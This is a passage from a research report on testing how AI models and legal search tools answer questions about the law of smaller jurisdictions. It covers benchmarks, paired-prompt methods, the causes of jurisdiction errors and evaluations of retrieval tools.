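The two editions also differ in ways that could affect the scores. A central team moderated the marks in 2025, but Allens did not moderate them for substance in 2024. The 2024 report was online by 2025, with sample answers and corrections, so newer models could have learned from it. However, Allens found no answers copied word for word.

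Models still wrongly applied foreign law in 2025. One question asked how a court would interpret a patent in light of newer gene-editing technology. Nearly all the answers across all models referred in some way to the doctrine of equivalents, which can extend a patent to variants outside its literal wording. Allens notes that the doctrine applies in places such as the United States and the United Kingdom, but not in Australia. One GPT-4o answer correctly stated that Australia doesn't have the doctrine, then used it anyway on the ground that a Canadian case had influenced Australian law. Other answers cited invented Australian cases to support using the doctrine.

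Web search can also bring in foreign law. For a contract question set in Parramatta, New South Wales, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on a crowd-sourced Canadian legal guide. Its only primary source was a 1962 English case.

Allens did not publish the share of answers that contained foreign law for either year. Its marking scheme has no separate mark for jurisdiction, so an answer based on EU law loses marks for substance, just as one that misreads an Australian statute does. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether infection by foreign law became less common. *Breakthroughs and pitfalls* (Stiel, Chen and Tridgell, 2025) describes the benchmark as annual, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared, and all the models tested are now old.

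### Tests in other small jurisdictions

No comparable test seems to exist for Scotland, Canada, New Zealand or Singapore. For Scotland, there is only informed opinion. Law schools wrote in Scottish Legal News (*Scottish law schools reject claims they are lagging behind on AI*) that AI tools are often inaccurate, especially on Scots law.

Some Canadian tests measure other legal skills. Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2* (2026), for example, gave models Canadian court cases and asked questions about them. The top score was 79.31%, and Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had stopped rising. Models often relied on general knowledge instead of the cases provided, despite instructions not to. This could lead them to apply foreign law, but the published results don't separate such errors from others.

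For *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built 1,915 questions from Canadian federal legislation, noting that Canadian legal reasoning had no established benchmark. They used the questions to train a small model, then tested it with and without the text of the statute. Without the text, 83% of the model's quotations did not appear in the statute, compared with about 20% when it had the text. Some of the untraceable quotations could have come from American law, which would be easy to check by searching for them in American statutes.

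### Writing paired prompts

Testers can detect both errors with pairs of prompts that contain the same facts, where only one prompt names the place. Unlike CrossLex's matching task, this test doesn't give the model a list of conclusions to choose from, so it is closer to what users do.

The questions must be about points where the local rule differs from the rule a model is likely to apply instead. Otherwise an answer based on the wrong law will look correct. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of knowledge, offers a simple way to find such questions. It classes a question as "region-conditional" if people could plausibly ask it in several regions and the correct answer would differ because the rules differ. Questions about deadlines, tax thresholds and legal ages often qualify. The same approach works within a country. If most US states follow one rule and a few follow another, the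 questions should be about the law in those few states.

Before running the test, a lawyer should write down the answer under local law and the answer under each foreign law that the model might apply by mistake. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they designed CrossLex's wrong options, using templates for errors such as swapping two jurisdictions' rules. For Australia, the foreign laws should include English and EU law because of Allens' results, and American law because of Wang and Suresh's.

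Curran and colleagues used a prompt template with one slot for the scenario and another for the place, which makes pairs easy to produce. They named the city rather than just the country so that local ordinances could apply. In the version without a place, testers also have to remove indirect clues such as local agencies, currencies and spellings. Another version could restore some of those clues to test whether models use them as a careful adviser would.

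The rest of the prompt should match what the product's users will send. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, tells the model which legal system to apply and warns it not to mix Chinese and American law. Such a warning may suppress the error the tester is looking for. It belongs in the test only if the product also includes it, or as an extra condition to find out whether it helps.

### Marking the answers

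Each answer needs separate marks for its conclusion, source and jurisdiction. The marker checks whether the conclusion is right under the governing law, whether the cited source exists and supports the claim, and which jurisdiction's law the answer relies on. An answer can cite a foreign source, since an Australian court, for example, may find an English case persuasive. The marker records an error if the answer presents the foreign rule as local law or treats a persuasive source as binding.

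When a prompt doesn't name a place, the marker also needs to record whether the model asked for the location, covered several places, stated which place it was assuming, or assumed one without saying so. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating and who asks how many days there are to file a claim. A reply of "generally 30 days" fails. So does a refusal to discuss housing law at all, since the model could safely have explained how to request repairs. A good answer explains that and asks for the location and the date of notice before giving a deadline.

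They also propose limiting the credit for asking. An answer gets only part of the credit if it asks a useful question but also overclaims, and none if it states an unsupported deadline as settled law. They tested their labels on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so the trial illustrates how the marking would work but doesn't measure how often models fail.

### A worked example

One example is the price-index question, which Allens' *our approach* gives in full. In it, a website owner calculates a daily index from the prices of 20 consumer products, and a competitor copies it. The owner asks whether the competitor is infringing any intellectual property rights.

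In this form, the question is a weak test of jurisdiction. A lawyer might answer "possibly" both in the EU, because of the database right, and in Australia, because of copyright. A tester can distinguish the two legal systems by asking: "Leaving copyright aside, does the money I spent collecting the prices give me a right to stop my competitor copying them?" The answer may be yes under EU law, but it is no in Australia, which has no database right. One version of the prompt adds that both businesses are in Sydney, and the other names no place.

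The answers in this table are invented.

| Place in the prompt | Answer | Conclusion | Source | Jurisdiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney | Yes, under the EU's database right | Wrong | Real, but does not apply | EU law used as local law |
| Sydney | Yes, under *Navitaire v Jetstar* | Wrong | Invented | English case disguised as Australian |
| Sydney | No, citing an invented Australian case | Right | Invented | Australian |
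| Sydney | No, unlike in the EU, citing a genuine Australian authority | Right | Real and supports the claim | Australian, with a labelled comparison |
| None | Yes, under the database right | Depends on the place | Real | EU law assumed silently |
| None | Possibly in the EU, but not in Australia; where are you? | Right for both places | None given | Asked |

With a single mark for accuracy, the first two answers would count as the same error and the third could get full credit. At least one marker should also know the law that the model is likely to apply by mistake, as the *Navitaire* answer shows. An Australian lawyer could find that the case doesn't exist, but someone familiar with English law is more likely to recognise where it came from.

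This question can't detect a model that applies American law in Sydney, because the United States has no general database right either and the model would still reach the right conclusion. Catching this error requires another question, such as whether an employer can dismiss someone after three years without giving a reason. In most US states the answer is generally yes, while in Australia the employee could often claim unfair dismissal.

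With enough questions, developers can also use the pairs to decide which remedy to try. Suppose a model silently applies foreign law to 20 of 40 questions when the prompt names no place, but to only 2 when it names Sydney. Making users select their location, as Yao and colleagues' system does, would prevent most of these errors. If the model still applied foreign law to 15 of the questions about Sydney, the location would help much less, and the developer would have to find out why the model does not use the local rule.

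## Finding out why accuracy falls

A low score for a jurisdiction shows that a model makes mistakes there but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the model never saw a state's eviction statute, giving it the text may be enough. If it reads the statute and still applies the rule most other states follow, better search will help much less.

### What each cause predicts

At least five causes are plausible, and they predict different errors.

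| Possible cause | Answer from memory | Answer after the tester supplies the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model never saw the source | A guess, or another place's rule | Right |
| It saw the source rarely | Right on some attempts, wrong on others | Right |
| A more common rule overrides the local one | The common rule, often every time | Sometimes still the common rule |
| It cannot apply the rule | Possibly the right rule, but the wrong outcome | Still wrong, wherever the case is set |
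| The law changed after training | The old rule | Right, unless the old rule overrides the new one |

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tasks for language models, treats recalling a rule and applying it to facts as separate skills. A question that a model answers from memory tests both, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show which one failed. For example, any of the first three causes could explain the contrast between federal and state law that Curran and colleagues found in Sydney.

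### Rare facts

The classic evidence on the second cause comes from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models whose training text was public. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, got 25% of questions right when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

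People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents had caused the correct answers. Both versions did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with.

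They estimated from BLOOM's results that a model would need over 10^18 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to match people on rare questions. That estimate now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the fact and had it either continue the sentence or answer a question about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure.

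Yet without the surrounding text, these models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts, and they did worst on rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it could directly recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. When it reasoned before answering, its recall rose by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

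Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, found much less knowledge in five open models. They tested the models in Arabic and English on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, and labelled a fact unknown if a model got it right at most once in eight attempts. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. When Gemma 4 12B reasoned before answering, the share of facts it reliably knew rose only from 6.5% to 9% in Arabic and from 10% to 11.7% in English.

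The two studies test different models on different facts, and they measure different things. Aijaz and colleagues argue that most of the unknown facts are missing from the models, because the models almost never produced the right answer in any of the eight attempts. But they didn't give the models the original text to continue, so the models may have stored some of these facts but been unable to recall them. A well-known federal statute probably resembles the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, while a small town's parking ordinance may be closer to those in the Arabic test.

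Aijaz and colleagues also found that models from different developers tend to lack the same facts. For each pair of models, they divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one, and got 0.75 to 0.91. Some overlap is inevitable when most facts are unknown. For example, two unrelated models that each lacked 80% of the facts would score 0.64/0.96, or 0.67. But every pair overlapped more than chance would predict, so switching models may not help a user whose local law is obscure.

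Calderon and colleagues' completion test would suit legislation well, because the official wording is fixed. A tester can give a model the text of a section up to the deadline and see whether it supplies the right number of days. Some numbers are easy to guess, so the tester should repeat this with similar statutes passed after the model's training ended. If the model completes 25% of the new statutes correctly and 60% of the old ones, the share it has stored, *s*, follows from

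s + (1 − s) × 0.25 = 0.60

which gives about 47%.

### How much legal text there is

*MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) contains 689 GB of legal text in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions. About half of its tokens are American. Pile of Law, an English collection mainly from the United States, makes up 42% of the text. EU documents account for 26%, other national and international sources for 16%, and legal pages from the mC4 web collection for 15%.

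Niklaus and colleagues found legal text in only about one in a thousand mC4 pages. They searched for citations such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8", so they would have missed a plain-language guide for tenants that cites no statute. The true share is probably somewhat higher, and the pages they missed may be the ones most like the questions self-represented litigants ask.

The United States has about eight times Canada's population but far more than eight times as much open legal text. Pile of Law, which is mostly American, contains about 36 billion words, using Niklaus and colleagues' conversion of 8 GB to a billion words. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) describes an open collection of about 1 billion words, from over 116,000 decisions and 5,000 statutes and regulations.

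The differences in Europe are larger still. *Multi-Legal-Bench* draws on a collection of 165 million court decisions from 20 jurisdictions, and 81% of the decisions are Ukrainian.

| Country | Decisions in the collection |
| --- | --- |
| Ukraine | 134 million |
| Poland | 2.83 million |
| Netherlands | 920,000 |
| Czech Republic | 870,000 |
| France | 720,000 |
| Lithuania | 51,000 |

These counts don't show what share of its judgments each country publishes, because they don't include how many judgments its courts issue. The Czech decisions, for instance, come from the databases of the Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court, so the collection leaves out the country's trial courts.

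Lower-court decisions are also scarce in Turkish data. For *HUKUKBERT* (2026), a language model for Turkish law, researchers collected 27 GB of legal text. Decisions of the Supreme Court of Appeals made up 60% of it and those of the regional appeal courts 7%. Another 23% combined local court decisions with legislation, scholarship and Constitutional Court cases. A model trained on this text would get much more of its data from the highest courts than from lower courts, which could produce an accuracy gap between court levels like the one Dahl and colleagues looked for in the United States.

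The amount of text is only a rough guide to how often a particular rule appears in a model's training data. Millions of Ukrainian judgments may quote the same few articles of a code, while one county's noise ordinance may appear only once in a large American collection. To repeat Kandpal and colleagues' analysis for law, a researcher would have to count the documents that state each rule.

### When a common rule overrides a local one

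Even a rule that a model has seen many times can lose out to a more common one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on artificial statements in pairs that shared most of their wording but had different correct endings. One kind of statement appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The models tended to give the common ending where the rare one was correct, and this error increased with the logarithm of the ratio *P* between the two frequencies:

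R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R is the rate at which a model wrongly gives the common ending, divided by the rate at which it gives that ending when that ending is right. α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 10:1 to 50:1 adds as much error as going from 2:1 to 10:1.

The error also increased when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the statement. A long account of an eviction that mentions Wyoming once is an example, because almost all of its wording could come from any state. A tester could check for the effect by shortening the facts or repeating the state's name. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the strength of the effect in current models is uncertain.

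Wrong answers can help explain why accuracy falls. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. When the correct answer is obscure, however, most alternatives are more popular, so this figure doesn't prove that popularity caused the errors. A model's wrong answers about Wyoming law are more informative if they repeatedly match one specific rule from another jurisdiction.

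An amended law creates the same competition, because people have had years to write about the old version. Dahl and colleagues (2024) found in *Hallucinating Law* that errors were common on the Supreme Court's newest cases, and they suggest that models' best performance may lag several years behind current law. But the newest cases in their sample were from 2015, years before developers trained the models, so training cutoffs can't explain those errors. A more likely reason is that fewer documents discussed these cases. Testers should compare a model's accuracy on rules that changed shortly before its cutoff with its accuracy on rules that changed after it. Errors on the first group would show that the model can miss a change even when its training period covered it.

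### The same facts under three rules

US states often answer the same legal question differently. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (2026), Doyle and Tucker used this existing variation as a natural experiment. They compared a majority rule, which most states follow, with a minority rule, which only a few follow, and a hypothetical rule, which no state has adopted. They assumed that majority rules appear most often in training text and hypothetical rules least often.

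The rules covered damages (money that a court awards for harm), hearsay (the use in court of statements made outside it) and noncompete agreements (which stop employees from joining competitors). For each area, Doyle and Tucker used 8 to 12 simple fact patterns, built so that the outcome depended on the rule. They told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, then gave it a rule and the facts, so it had to apply the rule but didn't have to remember it.

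For example, suppose that a pedestrian who is 40% at fault for an accident suffers a loss of $100,000. Under the majority approach, which reduces damages in proportion to fault, the pedestrian receives $60,000. A few states award nothing to anyone who is even partly at fault. A hypothetical rule could subtract twice the pedestrian's share of the fault, leaving $20,000. (This example is invented.)

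The models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones. They should have done equally well on all three if they simply applied the rule in the prompt, and worst on hypothetical rules if only familiarity mattered. Doyle and Tucker conclude that performance may depend on how closely a task resembles the training data rather than on a general ability to reason about law, and that common rules may interfere with applying uncommon ones that contradict them. They also think benchmarks built from common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason about law.

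The experiment suggests that models use the rule in the prompt, but less reliably when the rule is unfamiliar. No model can have memorised the outcome under a rule that no state has adopted, and defaulting to the majority rule would give the wrong answer. Apart from lucky guesses, correct answers under these hypothetical rules must therefore come from using the rule in the prompt, so the results don't show that models can't reason about law.

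Interference from the majority rule doesn't fully explain why minority rules had the lowest scores, since the majority rule contradicts the hypothetical rules too. Perhaps textbooks discuss majority and minority rules together, so that the wording of one makes a model more likely to produce the other. Minority rules may also be harder to apply, which Doyle and Tucker could check by giving the same questions to lawyers.

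The number of states that follow a rule is also an imperfect measure of how often it appears in text. California is in the minority in refusing to enforce nearly all noncompete agreements, but lawyers and journalists write about its rule often. The test is also small, with 24 to 36 fact patterns in total. A score of 80% on 30 fact patterns has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and testing more models on the same facts wouldn't make the facts more representative.

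Kandpal and colleagues got more encouraging results from supplying the source. When they gave models a paragraph containing the answer, the models were no longer less accurate on rare facts. This may be because an obscure trivia fact seldom conflicts with a better-known one, whereas a minority rule contradicts the rule that dominates textbooks. If so, supplying the law will help most where local law is only obscure, and less where it departs from a well-known rule.

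Co and Konuganti found a similar effect in chess. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 positions to play under standard rules and under a variant in which captures blow up neighbouring pieces. The models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the variant as under standard rules. More reasoning made the loss smaller. The test used only positions where the best standard move is a severe blunder in the variant, so it shows how strongly habits from standard chess interfere with applying new rules, not how well the models play the variant in general.

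### A three-step diagnosis

A tester can combine these ideas by asking each question three times, in separate sessions. The model answers first from memory, then with the text of the governing rule, and finally with an altered version of that text. The following invented results are for 100 questions about deadlines, fees and notice periods in a small US state.

| Step | What the model receives | Accuracy |
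| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The facts, the state and the date | 55% |
| 2 | The same, plus the current rule | 90% |
| 3 | The same, but with a changed number in the rule | 70% |

Everyone in the questions should live in the state whose law the questions test, because otherwise the test also measures whether the model can work out which state's law applies. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes a defamation case in which both parties lived in Nebraska and their relationship was centred there. The court applied Nebraska law, although the plaintiff's reputation had suffered in South Dakota.

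Supplying the rule raises accuracy from 55% to 90% and removes 35 of the 45 errors, so most of the errors occurred because the model didn't have the rule or didn't recall it. The wrong answers help to identify the cause. Suppose that landlords in this state must return deposits within 14 days, that the limit was 21 days until last year, and that most other states allow 30. An answer of 21 days suggests that the model used outdated law, and an answer of 30 suggests that it used the more common rule. A model that never saw the statute might also guess 30, but the completion test can show whether it has stored the real text.

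At most, all ten remaining errors happened because the model couldn't apply a rule it was given. A lawyer should read all ten, since some may come from ambiguous facts or mistakes in the answer key.

In the third step, the tester changes 14 days to 45, which matches neither the old limit nor the common one. The altered rule is no harder to apply, yet accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, so the model was right with the real rule and wrong with the altered one on at least 20 questions. If it still answers "14 days" on those questions, it is relying on what it remembers about this state. If it answers "30 days", it is applying the common rule instead of the text. The 90% therefore overstates how well the model applies what it reads, and 70% is a better estimate for rules it has never seen.

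The format and number of questions affect these conclusions. With yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure gets half of its guesses right, so a score of 55% would mean that it knew only 10% of the answers. Scores of 90% and 70% would mean that it knew 80% and 40%. With 100 questions, the margin of error for the drop from 90% to 70% is about 11 points, but with 20 questions it would be about 24, and the drop could be due to chance.

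To explain an accuracy gap, the tester has to run the same steps in a second jurisdiction. Suppose a large state scores 85% from memory, 92% when the model is given the rule, and 72% when the rule is changed. The small state trails by 30 points from memory but only 2 points when the model has the rule, so almost all of the gap comes from law the model doesn't know or fails to recall. Changing the rule lowers accuracy by 20 points in both states, so the model's weakness with changed rules doesn't explain why the small state does worse.

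A high score on the altered rule can also be a warning sign, because a model that follows every altered rule might also follow a repealed statute that a search tool retrieves by mistake. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to accept authoritative but false legal text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. The tester can run the third step in two versions. The first tells the model to treat the text as the law for this exercise, and the model should apply the altered rule. The second presents the text without comment, and a good answer would point out that it doesn't match the state's actual law.

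### Models with secret training data

These steps can show that a model fails to recall a rule, but not how often the rule appeared in its training text. For most commercial models, only the developer can count that. Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate the counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a public collection of web pages.

Open models with public training text allow a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues compared OLMo's answers with its training text, Dolma, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to override less frequent knowledge. A legal researcher could count the documents in Dolma that give each US state's deposit rule, then check whether OLMo's accuracy rises with the count and whether its errors match the most common rule.

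The results might apply to commercial models too, because public text collections cover similar facts. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.97. But a commercial developer may have licensed a legal database or filtered out court records, and either could change the counts for law without affecting those for trivia. A tester can therefore report that a commercial model gets a state's rule wrong without the text and right with it, but can't attribute the errors to scarce training data unless the developer publishes the counts or lets someone else search the data.

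## Testing whether legal search tools close the gap

In the three-step diagnosis, the tester gives the model the correct rule. A legal search tool has to find the rule first, so its accuracy depends on the search as well as the model.

In principle, search should help most with obscure jurisdictions. A model may recall a rule reliably only if the rule appears many times in its training data, but a search tool needs only one copy to find it.

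### How retrieval works and where it fails

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of retrieval tools into searching for documents and generating an answer from them. Many tools search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The tool converts the question and every passage into embeddings and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This kind of search can mishandle jurisdiction in at least four ways.

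The database may not contain the source. In June 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) described a new international research feature that covers EU law and the national law of only two countries, France and Germany. Case law databases are also limited by how many judgments each country publishes.

A search tool that relies on similarity alone may rank another jurisdiction's law above the one that governs, because statutes from different states often use similar words. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a system that detects the jurisdiction in a question, searches only that jurisdiction's documents and moves primary legislation up the ranking. Its evaluation on 50 questions measured whether answers followed the retrieved sources and addressed the question, so an accurate summary of the wrong country's law could pass both checks.

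The retrieved text may be out of date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval tends to replace invented citations with real documents that are outdated or incomplete. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion-law test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, which was still valid but described *Casey*.

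Finally, the model may misread a document even when the search finds the right one. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in one case. It also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

Testers can distinguish these failures if they save the documents the tool retrieves. If the governing text is missing from the results, they should check whether the database contains it. If the current text is in the results and the answer is still wrong, the model caused the error.

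### Specialised American tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial tools 202 questions about US law between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer, including a source from the wrong jurisdiction.

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to 62%, so nearly half of its complete answers contained hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to the limited collection it searches, which contains only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers.

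All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search. Hallucinations were slightly more common on the 70 questions about jurisdictional differences or changes in the law. That group combines disagreements between circuits with overruled cases and new developments, so the result doesn't show whether differences between jurisdictions or changes over time caused the increase.

These results apply to the versions on sale in spring 2024. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that commercial tools "still hallucinate" on 17% to 33% of queries, but its source is the 2024 test.

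### Questions about more than one jurisdiction

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three other legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without generative AI. It collected the AI products' answers to about 200 questions on US law in July 2025. Human graders scored the answers, with accuracy counting for 50% of the score, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

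Fourteen of the questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these averaged 14 points lower than on single-jurisdiction questions. ChatGPT was the only participant whose average didn't fall.

Fourteen questions are too few to measure the drop precisely. If scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 14 questions would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Counsel Stack timed out on one question, which asked for a survey of all 50 states. Scoring zero on it instead of the usual 78% would lower Counsel Stack's average for the group by more than 5 points. ChatGPT's exception is based on the same few questions, so it could also be due to chance.

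Even if the 14-point drop were measured precisely, it wouldn't show that the tools are more accurate on some jurisdictions than others. Suppose a tool is right about any single state's law 80% of the time and its errors are independent. It will be right about both of two states only 64% of the time, a 16-point drop even though it is equally accurate on every state. Vals AI gave partial credit, which would make the drop smaller.

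The study also made the search easier by telling participants which jurisdiction's law to search, because some products have jurisdiction filters. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore be better than those of the market as a whole.

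### Unemployment law in all 50 states

LaborBench gets closer to measuring gaps between places because it uses the same kinds of questions for every US state. It covers unemployment insurance, and its answer key comes from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile. The test in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) consists of 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state lets people collect benefits while they start a business.

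| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" answers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The 70% result for standard retrieval comes from the original LaborBench paper, and Afane and colleagues report the same figure. Westlaw's survey tool answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis's did so too rarely. The published error counts imply that roughly 40% to 45% of the correct answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would score about 55% to 60%, similar to Westlaw.

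STARA is a research system built for statutes. It splits a state's code into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references that each one needs. A language model then judges every provision that passes a keyword filter, so the system doesn't rely on a ranking to put the right provision among the first few results. However, the filter sometimes excluded provisions with unusual wording. STARA also missed rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because it searched only statutes, and those rules appear in regulations or agency policy.

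Only two of STARA's 181 apparent false "yes" answers came from citing the wrong state's law. Expired law was a bigger problem. For example, Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and the questions didn't specify whether such rules counted.

Results also depend on how the tester asks. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

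### When the experts' answer key is wrong

Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the statutes and found that 135 were correct. The government lawyers had missed these provisions, including a West Virginia statute that lets the state recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Correcting these omissions raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

This 92% isn't directly comparable to the 70% for standard retrieval because the two figures use different answer keys. On the original key, STARA's lead was 13 to 17 points. Afane and colleagues didn't fully recheck the commercial tools, which may also have found some of the missing provisions. But even if Westlaw had answered "yes" in all 135 cases, its accuracy would have risen only to about 66%.

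The corrected score may also be slightly too high. The recheck covered only answers where STARA and the key disagreed, so if both missed a provision, STARA's answer still counts as right. Some of the researchers also helped develop STARA.

The omissions varied by state. The answer key had missed nine provisions for Michigan, affecting about 29% of the questions on that state, but STARA found none missing for Arizona or Kentucky. A perfect tool marked against the original key would have scored about 71% in Michigan and possibly 100% in Kentucky. Because a faulty key can create an accuracy gap where none exists, the lawyer who checks the marking should sample answers from every jurisdiction.

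Other retrieval tests have less reliable answer keys than this one. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) attributes poor labels in many legal tests to a failure to involve legal experts. In *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, Butler, Butler and Malec (2025) inspected two datasets that automatically paired the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases with whatever the lawyers had cited, and found that many of the paired texts were irrelevant to each other.

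### False but authoritative-looking text

Molfetta and colleagues tested how misleading text affects models' answers. They used 1,127 AI-generated multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered without documents, then with the right documents, and then with altered ones. The altered documents had different details, such as dates or scope, that pointed towards a wrong answer. The prompt allowed models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

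| Model | No documents | Right documents | Altered documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the altered documents led the two stronger models to wrong answers they would often have avoided without documents. Even when only a fifth of the passages were altered, GPT-OSS 20B scored about 36%, compared with 53.9% without documents.

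Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to defer more to false authority, though Qwen-3 4B did slightly worse with altered documents than the larger Qwen-3 8B. The models that gained most from correct text also tended to lose most from false text, which suggests that both effects come from following the documents closely.

A real search tool could fail more or less often than the 14% found here, because an AI model wrote the alterations to mislead and the researchers supplied the documents directly instead of searching for them. In practice, an official website may note that a statute has been repealed. Nobody seems to have tested whether the risk is greater for obscure jurisdictions, but it could be, because a model with little information about a place's law has less basis for rejecting a false text about it.

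### Retrieval tests by country

The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark covers the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Australia, Ireland and Singapore, but it can't be used to compare them because the tasks differ. The British task is to match laws with their official long titles, while the Australian task is to find guidance that answers taxpayers' questions. Butler and colleagues also report scores by type of document, not by country. Their company, Isaacus, makes Kanon 2, the embedding model that ranked first.

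That ranking didn't hold in Canada, where Kanon 2 did slightly worse than the other embedding models tested in *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 532 AI-generated questions based on Canadian court decisions. Each question begins with the user's province. Law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. Zhao and colleagues left out Quebec because of its civil law.

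The next table shows the share of the listed relevant cases that appeared in the top ten results, and the share of claims in the tool's answer that the reference answer supported.

| Models used | Cases found: Ontario | Cases found: British Columbia | Cases found: Alberta | Claims supported: Ontario | Claims supported: British Columbia | Claims supported: Alberta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
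| Gemini | 48% | 45% | 43% | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| Gemma | 46% | 35% | 44% | 50% | 54% | 48% |
| Qwen | 44% | 39% | 39% | 46% | 42% | 45% |

All three systems found more relevant cases for Ontario than for any other province, but this didn't consistently lead to better answers. With Gemma, British Columbia had the worst search results and the best answers. One reason may be that several cases can support the same answer. Experts who reviewed the results for 30 questions found that some cases counted as wrong were in fact relevant. Many of the differences between provinces are also small enough to be due to chance.

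Finding the right cases didn't prevent unsupported claims. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models only passages from the listed cases, 20% to 25% of the claims in the models' answers had no support in those passages. Some of these were harmless background, but in a sample of 25 from Gemma's answers, 58% were hallucinations, such as misapplied legal tests.

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) has 317 questions covering two jurisdictions and two languages. Anyone comparing its two halves would have to separate the effect of language from the effect of law, as with the exams from Taiwan and Switzerland.

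### Agents that search the web

Newer systems can search, read what they find and search again. Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models as such agents on 413 questions about US law written by practising lawyers. The agents could search the web and CourtListener's case law for up to three hours per question. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion on the lawyers' list, about nine on average, and its citations passed a check.

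The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully right with search and 8.7% without. Search helped every model, and even the weakest model with search got 12.6%, more than the best model without it. Scores have since risen. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a public ranking based on 208 of the questions, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on November 5, 2026 with 55.8%, compared with 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

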